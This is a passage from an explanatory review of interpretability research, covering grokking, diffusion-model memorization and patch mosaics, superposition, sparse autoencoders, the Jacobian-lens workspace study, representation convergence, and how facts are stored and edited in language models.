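The crossing point was a good guide to the model size at which grokking began. Across ten versions of the task, each with a different prime modulus, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, though the actual size was typically about 32% below the prediction. The formulas also implied that no model of any size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. Song and Ye still found five cases above that limit, at moduli of 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

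Many of Song and Ye's smaller models had room to memorize all the answers but learned the rule immediately anyway, because the rule was quicker to learn. This qualifies the idea, suggested by Morris and colleagues, that a model generalizes because it has run out of room to memorize. The evidence is limited to tiny models and one family of tasks, and the predictions need recalibrating whenever the training settings change. The measured time for learning the rule may also include some memorization, since both can happen in the same run.

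### Why a perfect image generator would only copy

A sum has one right answer, which a model can reach by learning a rule. An image generator has to produce new images, but one that fit its training data perfectly would only reproduce the images it was trained on.

To remove noise from a picture, a diffusion model needs to know which way to change the pixels. The score is the direction in which a small change to a noisy picture raises its probability fastest. If y is the noisy picture and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, an old result in statistics gives the score as:

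score(y) = (average of the clean pictures that could have produced y − y) / σ²

The average weights each clean picture by how likely it is to be the source of y. A network that estimates the clean picture, or the noise in y, therefore also estimates the score.

A training set might contain just two "pictures" of one pixel each, one black (−1) and one white (+1). If σ is 0.5 and the noisy pixel has the value 0.2, the usual formula for random noise gives an 83% chance that it started as white and a 17% chance that it started as black. The average starting value is 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66, so the score is (0.66 − 0.2) / 0.25, or about 1.8. The score is positive, so the pixel gets lighter. That makes white a more likely source at the next step, which strengthens the pull towards white. As the noise shrinks to zero, the pixel becomes exactly white.

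*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) explains that the same thing happens with whole photographs. A picture slightly closer to one training picture than to the others moves towards it, and the pull grows until the result is a copy. A network that minimized its training loss perfectly on a finite set of pictures would produce only those pictures.

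Maillard and Goldt (2026) point out in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* that a classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new pictures, whereas an image generator with a perfect fit usually just reproduces its examples. A diffusion model therefore needs an imperfect fit to produce new pictures, and several teams have tried to explain why the imperfections lead to sensible pictures rather than a mess.

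### Stopping before the copies appear

One explanation is that developers stop training before the network has time to memorize. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance from the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

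In a network with 4 million parameters, the generated faces reached their best quality after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after roughly 300 steps per training picture, which would be 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and 3 million for 10,000. A larger training set therefore leaves a longer period in which the network makes good faces that are not copies. With a few hundred pictures or fewer, copying starts before the quality peaks.

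Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the whole dataset at every step, so that each picture had appeared equally often after any given number of steps. Copying still began later with larger datasets, so the delay is not only due to each picture appearing less often. Their explanation is that, when there is little noise, the exact score for a finite training set changes very abruptly between one training picture and the next. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and a smooth version of the score is close to the one that an unlimited supply of faces would give.

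Longer training turns the diffusion model's general knowledge of faces into copies of its training images. This is the reverse of grokking, where longer training replaced a memorized table with a rule. The difference probably arises because weight decay favored the rule in modular addition, whereas a diffusion model that fits its training objective exactly can only reproduce its training images. In both cases, memorization takes longer as the dataset grows.

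The networks had between 1 million and 16 million parameters, and most experiments used a simpler training method than developers usually choose. The same two stages appeared in tests with the usual method on artificial data, but after far fewer steps. Bonnaire and colleagues expect that, with enough training pictures, a given network can't memorize them however long it trains.

### Different training pictures, the same new face

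A network that doesn't copy its training pictures could still depend heavily on which pictures it trained on. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this by training pairs of networks on sets of faces with no pictures in common, then giving both networks in each pair the same random noise to start from.

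With up to 100 training pictures each, the two networks copied pictures from their own sets. With 1,000, they produced slightly distorted versions of training pictures. With 100,000, they produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble any picture in either set. These faces must come from what the two sets have in common and from tendencies introduced by the networks' design and training.

To find those tendencies, the team examined how the networks remove noise. In effect, a network breaks a noisy picture into wave-like patterns that follow the outlines of the objects in it, then keeps the strong patterns and weakens the rest. An ideal method of this kind would multiply a pattern of strength s by:

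s² / (s² + σ²)

It would keep 90% of a pattern three times as strong as the noise, but 10% of a pattern a third as strong. This suits photographs, which are mostly smooth areas with clear edges. The networks partly used the same patterns even on artificial pictures where other patterns would have worked better, so the tendency doesn't come from the data alone.

This seems to depend on the type of network. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further evidence for these patterns in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. But the transformer-based image generator it examines doesn't appear to favour them.

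Two networks that agree could also share the same fault. Maillard and Goldt studied the simplest possible generative models, which can be analyzed exactly. Two such models begin to agree when the number of training examples becomes comparable to the number of values in each example. At that point, they may still have missed the most important factor behind the data, such as the pose or the lighting in a set of photographs. They learn that factor only when the number of examples per value exceeds 1/β², where β is the factor's strength relative to the noise. If β is 0.5, that takes more than four examples per value. Maillard and Goldt found signs of the same gap between agreeing and learning the main factor in the data of Kadkhodaie and colleagues. The matching faces are therefore strong evidence against copying, but weaker evidence that the networks learned everything important about faces.

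Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, describes a third kind of picture that is most common around the transition from copying to novelty. A network produces these "spurious" pictures repeatedly from different noise, as if it had memorized them, but they match no training picture and can combine parts of several.

### Mosaics of patches

The work on faces explains when networks stop copying, but it doesn't predict which new picture a network will make. Kamb and Ganguli make that prediction for convolutional networks by building two of the networks' limitations into the formula for the score. One is locality, meaning that the change to each pixel depends only on a patch of the picture around it. The other is shift invariance, meaning that a network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies in the picture.

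A network with both limitations can at best compare each patch of a noisy picture, rather than the whole picture, with all the patches in the training set. It moves the patch's central pixel towards the centres of the ones that match, so different parts of the picture can move towards patches from different training pictures. When the process ends, every pixel has the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

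Their simplest example is a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. A network that fit this set perfectly could produce only those two pictures. Suppose instead that each pixel depends only on the 3 × 3 block around it. The training set contains just two kinds of block, all black and all white, so each pixel in a finished picture must have the majority colour of its block. A lone black pixel on white breaks this rule, since the other eight pixels in its block are white. A black stripe one pixel wide also breaks it, because the block around each of its pixels has three black pixels and six white ones. But a stripe two pixels wide follows the rule, because the block around each of its pixels has six black pixels and three white ones.

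A picture 32 pixels wide can be divided into 16 such stripes, each either black or white. If opposite edges count as neighbours, every combination follows the rule. Two training pictures therefore allow 2¹⁶, or 65,536, pictures, without counting other shapes. Nearly all of them are new, and no block in them is equally close to both training blocks.

The team then compared the formula's pictures with those of trained networks that started from the same noise. They took only the patch size at each stage from the trained networks. The table shows the median r², a measure of agreement in which 1 is a perfect match. ResNet and U-Net are two common designs of convolutional network.

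| Training pictures | ResNet | U-Net | U-Net with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 | not tested |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 | not tested |
| Mixed objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 | not tested |

The U-Net result for faces comes from a version of the formula without shift invariance, in which each patch has to come from the same place in a training picture. The U-Net can use the edges of the picture to locate a pixel, which helps with faces because eyes and mouths are nearly always in similar places. The ResNet's receptive field was too small for this, and its faces were less orderly.

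These results are impressive for a formula that involves no training, although the pictures were tiny and the networks simple. They can be reconciled with the finding that networks trained on different faces produce the same new face. Although a mosaic consists of pieces of particular training pictures, two large sets of faces probably contain very similar small patches, so two local networks could easily build similar mosaics. Early stopping is also compatible with this account, because it concerns how long a network can train before it copies, while the patch formula concerns what a local network makes when it can't copy whole pictures.

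### Extra fingers and limbs

The patch formula also explains a well-known fault of image generators. The networks that Kamb and Ganguli trained on clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes. The formula produced the same mistakes when it started from the same noise.

In the early steps, each pixel depends on a large area, and the rough layout of the picture takes shape. The area then shrinks to less than about five pixels across in the late steps, when part of a picture can turn into a trouser leg without information about how many legs there are elsewhere. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, studied how distant parts of a picture come to depend on each other in such networks. In a toy example and in handwritten digits, the influence spread outwards gradually, as randomly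 moving particles do. The late steps therefore leave little chance to correct a mistake in the layout.

Hands are especially hard for a process like this. In a photograph of a hand, a small patch in the middle typically shows part of a finger with another finger on each side. A hand with six fingers is made up of the same kinds of patches. No small patch shows all the fingers, so each one can look normal even when the total is wrong.

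Adults who draw badly may draw fingers that look like sausages and bend in impossible places, but they usually draw five, because they know how many fingers a hand has and lack only the skill to draw them. A diffusion model can draw six fingers, each with convincing skin, joints and nails. The closest human equivalent would be a group of skilled painters who each paint a small part of a hand without seeing the rest. The model can produce realistic skin without having learned how many fingers a hand has, so an extra finger doesn't mean that it draws badly.

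Attention can reduce the problem because it lets distant parts of a picture affect each other directly. The patch formula predicted the pictures from the table's attention network less accurately than those from the other networks, but still much more accurately than a formula that copies whole training pictures (0.77 compared with 0.48). In the largest group of cases, the network seemed to turn the formula's jumbled mosaic into a recognizable object with a similar layout. In others, its picture was as incoherent as the formula's.

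In 2025, Kamb and Ganguli still described wrong numbers of fingers and limbs as notorious. Leading commercial generators now usually give a person in a simple portrait five fingers on each hand, so a normal hand is no longer good evidence that a photograph is real. This is a general impression, not a measured error rate. These generators are far larger than the networks in the experiments, and they use attention and written descriptions. Too narrow a view in the late steps may therefore not be the main cause of the mistakes they still make. If it is the main cause, those mistakes should be most common where many similar parts are small and close together, as in clasped hands or the background of a crowd.

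## How concepts are encoded in a network's activity

Nanda and colleagues could work out how a small network adds because they had a single rule to look for. A large language model deals with many subjects, and nobody has a list of the properties it encodes. The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per property, where a neuron is one of the numbers in the lengthened vector inside a feed-forward layer. For example, one neuron would be active whenever a text mentioned dogs, and at no other time. Researchers could then tell which properties the network had detected by checking which neurons were active.

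### From neurons to directions

Some neurons respond to a single feature. Image classifiers, for example, have neurons that respond to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022). Many neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In a small language model that Anthropic examined in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

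One explanation is that networks encode a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which usually involves many neurons at once. With only two neurons, one feature might have the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another the direction (0.8, −0.6). Each neuron's activity then depends on both features, although the directions are at right angles and the features don't interfere with each other. If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and directions w₁, w₂ and so on, the activation vector is:

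h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

If a feature is encoded as a direction, the next layer can pick it out in one step. This is because each layer begins with weighted sums of its inputs, and a weighted sum measures how far a vector extends in a particular direction. Early evidence for this encoding came from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

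### More features than dimensions

A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model probably needs far more features than that. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network can encode extra features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. It causes interference, in which an active feature looks like slight activity in the features whose directions overlap with its own.

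Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in a toy model. It takes a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter vector with a matrix W, and tries to restore the list with the same matrix turned on its side:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b is a bias, an adjustable number added to each output. In the artificial data, each feature is usually absent and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between input and output, with more weight on important features.

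With five features and two dimensions, the model represented more features when they were absent more often. When all five were always present, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours.

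An active feature in the pentagon adds cos 72° = 0.31 of its strength to the outputs of its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 of its strength to those of the two features further away. ReLU removes the negative interference, and a bias of −0.31 removes the rest when only one feature is active. The table gives the outputs for directions of length 1 and active features of strength 1.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
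|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias also lowers the correct output to 0.69 in the first row, which the model can offset by making the directions slightly longer. The errors in the last row are more serious, because features 1 and 3 both disappear and feature 2 appears although it is absent from the input. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, two or more are active in only about 8% of inputs, so the model makes such mistakes rarely enough for the arrangement to be useful overall.

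In this kind of error, the network handles each concept correctly on its own, but an unusual combination of concepts produces a false signal for another. This has no obvious counterpart in a damaged copy or a wrong rule. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network fail.

They also warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that random starting values can give a neuron several features even when there are more neurons than features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions noise and certain restrictions during training. A neuron with mixed responses therefore does not prove that the network has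 run out of dimensions. If superposition is the cause, it should mostly affect rare features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that frequent features may need cleaner directions because they would interfere with others more often.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find the direction for a property that a researcher has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders look for directions without such a list. Researchers run a large amount of text through a language model, save the activation vectors h from one layer, and train a small second network on them:

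features: f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

reconstruction: ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first line turns a vector of a few thousand numbers into a much longer list, often with millions of entries. The second line rebuilds the original vector as a sum of directions, one for each nonzero entry. The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction. The second part penalizes activity in the list, so training favours reconstructions that use few features, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. Researchers then collect the texts in which each feature is most active and label the feature themselves or have another language model label it.

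This can go wrong in the pentagon, where features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same vector as feature 2 at strength 0.62. No method could tell the two cases apart from the vector alone. When features 1 and 3 are the active ones, the penalty leads to the wrong answer, because feature 2 alone uses less activity. Exact coincidences like this should be much rarer in thousands of dimensions.

The best-known demonstration is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Adly Templeton, Tom Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active when the model processed mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages or photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the team fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself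 as the bridge. Another feature was active on errors in code, and increasing it made the model predict an error message for correct code.

These interventions show that the directions can drive behaviour. But setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum puts the network into a state it never reaches by itself, so the interventions are weaker evidence of how it uses the features in ordinary text. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more specific test with a related method. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

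Autoencoders have done less well in comparisons with simpler tools. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested ways of making two Gemma models write about a chosen concept, and written instructions worked better than any method that changed the activations. Autoencoders were not competitive at this or at detecting concepts. They probably failed partly because their features were chosen by how well they matched a concept, an approach that also worked poorly in *Decodability is Not Causality*.

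The features that autoencoders find also describe only part of a network's activity. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained part can affect a model's predictions. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

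The features found also depend on the autoencoder. A larger autoencoder often splits a feature found by a smaller one into several narrower features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random starting values, and only about 30% of the features were the same. There may therefore be no single correct list of a model's features, or there may be one that the method only partly recovers.

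Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied autoencoders to transformers with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The features they found were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models, according to the usual automatic scores. A likely reason is that the text has structure. Even in an untrained network, the word "dog" always enters as the same vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog". A feature with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is better evidence because it responds to the bridge in different languages and in photographs, which have no words in common.

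### Days on a circle and characters on a curve

Some properties don't fit on a single direction. If a model encoded the days of the week as strengths from 1 to 7 along one direction, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, although they are next to each other. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) found that several language models instead place the days on a circle, about 51 degrees apart, and the months on another. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the activations to another day's place on the circle changed the answers to questions such as "Which day is two days after Monday?" The circle resembles the angles in the network that learned modular addition, but these models were trained on ordinary text.

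In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a more complicated curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model text with line breaks at a fixed width, as in an old email, and studied how it predicts the next break. A person can see the margin, but the model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains.

The model encodes the number of characters so far on the current line as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions. A straight line would make 41 and 42 hard to tell apart unless it were extremely long, and a separate dimension for every count would require too many dimensions. On a winding curve, neighbouring counts stay close together but distant ones point in clearly different directions. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to find its place on the curve. Attention heads then rotate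 the curve for the current count against the curve for the line width to estimate the space left, which the model compares with the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues also found character sequences that disrupt this mechanism, much like visual illusions. Two @ signs in a row, which have a special meaning in records of changes to computer code, can interfere with the heads that measure the distance from the last line break. The model then misjudges the length of a line it could otherwise count correctly.

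A sparse autoencoder splits such a curve into a family of features, each active over a range of counts, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. None of these features encodes the count by itself. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds similar features in models with public parameters, and notes that automatic labels often fail to describe what the features do. The curve still lies in ordinary dimensions that the next layer can read with weighted sums, so the result extends the idea of features as directions more than it contradicts it.

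### Concepts that a model can name

Features and curves describe what a network encodes, but the network may use some of that information for only one purpose. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for information that a network can use for many purposes. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain's specialized processes run separately until selected information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available for speech and reasoning.

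The team, at Anthropic, developed a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the vector at one layer affects the final layer's vectors at the same and later positions, and averages the result over a thousand texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. To read an activation vector h, the lens applies J and then the model's own final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

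Here, norm rescales the vector, and W and softmax are the matrix and formula the model normally uses to compute its token probabilities. The result is a ranking of the words that h would tend to make the model output at some point, averaged over many contexts. This gives each word in the vocabulary a direction. At any point, only about 25 of these directions are clearly active, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

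The most important tests are interventions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the team swapped the activation levels along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

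The team also tested whether this small part of the activity matters more than the rest. They estimated the direction of each hidden concept without the lens, then split it into a part that the lens directions could account for and a remainder. The lens part had only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the team held the lens part fixed.

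A workspace should make one piece of information available to many processes. To test this, the team swapped one concept for another, for instance France for China in sentences about a country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the expected answer, and 101 did when the swap was twice as strong. Countries worked best and number words worst. The success rate is well below what a fully shared format would give, though the lens may have the wrong directions for numbers.

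Other information bypasses the workspace. When the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The line-break task gave a similar result. While the model was continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked for the line's length, its answer was "46", and the same swap changed it to "65".

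A model can therefore use information correctly in one task and give a wrong answer about the same information in another, at least after an intervention. People have a similar division between skills and knowledge they can put into words, as when someone types quickly but can't say where the letters are on the keyboard. For the same reason, a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, mention earlier work in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. Their commentary, which Anthropic invited, is *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

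Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position had little effect on how well the model answered multiple-choice questions or judged grammar. It badly reduced performance on translation, summaries and questions that need a hidden intermediate step. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

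In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, reports reproducing the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but less convinced of the finer details. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine "French" with "capital" directly, without first identifying France. In Anthropic's tests, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this shortcut. But on some of the questions Nanda tried with Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well.

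The results may not hold for every model. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports a failed replication on a much smaller model from 2019, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the workspace depends on model size. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) found similar content in Mamba models, which carry a running memory forward instead of relying on attention. Some of that content was in the memory, so reading the memory together with the usual vectors generally worked better than reading the vectors alone.

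The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" but not "prompt injection". It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it doesn't show how the model connects them. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly unreadable, either because there is nothing to name yet or because the method fails there. Dehaene and Naccache point out that a brain's workspace keeps information active through feedback loops, which are largely absent from a transformer. The experiments concern access to information, and the Anthropic team takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

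### Whether networks converge on one encoding

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and tasks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". In their view, as models get better, even those trained on pictures and those trained on text come to encode things in the same way. If every network had its own encoding, studying one would teach us little about others.

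The vectors of two networks can have different numbers of dimensions and different axes, so researchers compare the relations between items rather than the vectors themselves. For example, they might give a thousand photographs to an image model and the captions to a language model. For each photograph, they find the ten nearest photographs in the image model and count how many of those photographs' captions are among the ten nearest to its own caption in the language model. Unrelated models would agree on about 1% of neighbours by chance (10/999). This overlap measures local structure, while centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures global structure by comparing the similarities between all pairs of items.

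Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that bigger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated vectors, and the score rises with the number of dimensions if the number of test items stays the same. Researchers also often compare every pair of layers from two models and report the best match. Models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs that could match by chance, while two 12-layer models have 144.

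To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and measured how high the scores were by chance. With this correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. Items still tended to have the same neighbours in different models, but not at the same distances. A language model and an image model may both place wolves near dogs, for example, but one may place them closer together than the other.

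Later work has reopened the question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also corrected for chance and found that agreement extends beyond close neighbours to the links that connect all the items, and generally grows with model capacity. Agreement was much weaker when the measure required distances to match. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the loss of global convergence can result from how Gröger and colleagues corrected for choosing the best layer, and consider the matter open. The evidence for a shared pattern of neighbours is therefore fairly strong, but a shared geometry is doubtful.

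It is also unclear how much of the similarity comes from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity (CKA) score of 0.612 for trained models but 0.864 for untrained ones. Untrained networks of similar design probably keep much of the structure of their input, which would make their representations similar without any learning. Among trained models, the similarity was greatest in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Models can therefore encode a question similarly but process it differently afterward.

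Even complete agreement between networks would not establish that they encode reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to horses and also to cows on a dark night, correlations alone can't determine whether it means "horse", with occasional mistakes, or "horse or cow on a dark night", with none. Two networks could share that state and its ambiguity. The paper suggests looking at how a network uses its encodings in tasks, which would at least help to tell whether the response to a cow is a mistake.

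## How facts are stored, recalled and made up

A language model may encode the Space Needle as a pattern of activity, but to answer a question about the tower's location, it also needs parameters that link that pattern to Seattle. Researchers have looked for such links mainly in the feed-forward layers.

### A matrix as a memory

Leaving out the biases, a feed-forward layer turns the vector x at each position into:

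output = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) interprets this as a lookup. Each row of W₁ is a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and the corresponding column of W₂ is a value that favours the tokens likely to follow that pattern. The better the match, the more of the value the layer adds. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual number of pairs in a layer as four times the length of x.

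Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat W₂ as a single memory instead. The key k is the whole pattern of activity that reaches W₂ when the model has just read a subject such as "Space Needle", and the value v is a vector that encodes what the model has learned about the subject. The simplest way to store several pairs in one matrix is to add up their products:

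W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Looking up a key k then gives:

Wk = v₁(k₁·k) + v₂(k₂·k) + …

Each stored value counts in proportion to how far its key overlaps with k. If all keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the lookup returns exactly the right value. But suppose there are three keys and only two dimensions:

| Subject | Key | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | Seattle |
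| Eiffel Tower | (0.6, 0.8) | Paris |
| Montparnasse Tower | (0.6, −0.8) | Paris |

The key for the Eiffel Tower returns 0.6 of Seattle and 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 of Paris, so the answer is Paris by a narrow margin. The key for the Space Needle returns 1 of Seattle but 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 of Paris, so the answer is wrong, although every fact stored in the matrix was correct. The wrong answer is plausible because two similar towers are in Paris. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* attributes false statements in real models to a similar cause: frequent but false associations outweigh the correct ones.

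Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so keys overlap less, and training can find a better matrix than the plain sum. The sum is still more than an analogy, because according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), any linear layer that learns by the usual small steps can be rewritten as a memory whose keys are its training inputs. But if this description fits every such layer, we can't use it to identify which layer supplies a particular fact, and finding out requires an intervention.

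### Finding and editing a single fact

Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They ran it three times on each of 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", leaving out the last word. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's embeddings, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one vector from the first run.

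Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points lost. Restoring the feed-forward contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention contributions recovered only 1.6. Middle feed-forward layers therefore seem to retrieve information about a subject as soon as the model has processed its name, and attention later carries that information to the end of the sentence.

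The team then tried to change single facts. To give a key k* the new value v*, their method, called ROME, adds one correction to the matrix:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ / (u·k*)

Here, u is a version of k* chosen to disturb the other stored keys as little as possible. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. In the example with the three towers, the edit would correct the Space Needle by removing the unwanted 1.2 of Paris. But it would also remove all of Paris from the lookups for the two French towers, which would then return Seattle. A useful test of an edit therefore has to include similar subjects.

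For this test, Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time:

| Method | False answer preferred, original wording | False answer preferred, paraphrase | True answer still preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary further training | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. The edit included neither detail, but it had changed more than one sentence about Curie, and the model made up the rest of a medical career for him.

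These results are good evidence that a small change to one matrix can control a fact, but weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that the restoration test is a poor guide to which layer to edit. Since every layer adds to the same running vector, a value written into one layer can override what another layer supplied. According to the paper, the test still gives some information about where facts appear during recall, but finding where a fact appears and choosing where to edit it may be separate questions, in which case a successful edit doesn't confirm where the fact was stored.

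### Facts as positions on a map

In the memory described so far, keys are arbitrary labels and the matrix holds all the links. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that networks can also store links in the positions of the embeddings themselves. If e(u) is the embedding of an item u, the two kinds of memory score a possible link between u and v as follows:

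lookup table: e(u)ᵀ W e(v)

geometry: e(u)·e(v)

The main task resembles a metro map on which many lines start at one central station and never cross. The model learned every pair of neighbouring stations. For 75% of the lines, it also learned which station comes first on the way from the centre to the terminus. The test was to name that first station for the remaining lines.

If the model stored only a table of neighbours, it would have to trace a line back from its terminus, up to ten stops, without writing anything down. Training gave it no help with the stops in between, and the researchers think this should be extremely hard to learn. Yet the models reached up to 100% accuracy on the unseen lines, on maps with as many as 50,000 stations.

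They could do this because stations on the same line had similar embeddings, even if they had never appeared together in training. The model only had to pick the neighbour of the central station whose embedding best matched that of the terminus.

The same arrangement appeared when the team trained models on neighbouring pairs alone, so the route questions can't have caused it. Lack of space doesn't explain it either, because with embeddings of about 400 numbers, a layer has room for roughly 400², or 160,000, separate links. The map was also slower to learn. On tiny examples, it took about a hundred training steps to form, while a lookup table formed within two. Like Song and Ye's small models, these networks learned structure even though they had room to memorize, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues can only partly explain why.

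The evidence comes from artificial maps, so it is uncertain how much of a language model's knowledge is stored this way. Where it is, nearness could help the model make correct inferences that no training text contains, but it could also lead the model to falsely link things that are merely close. Editing one fact might also shift many others.

### Recall in two steps

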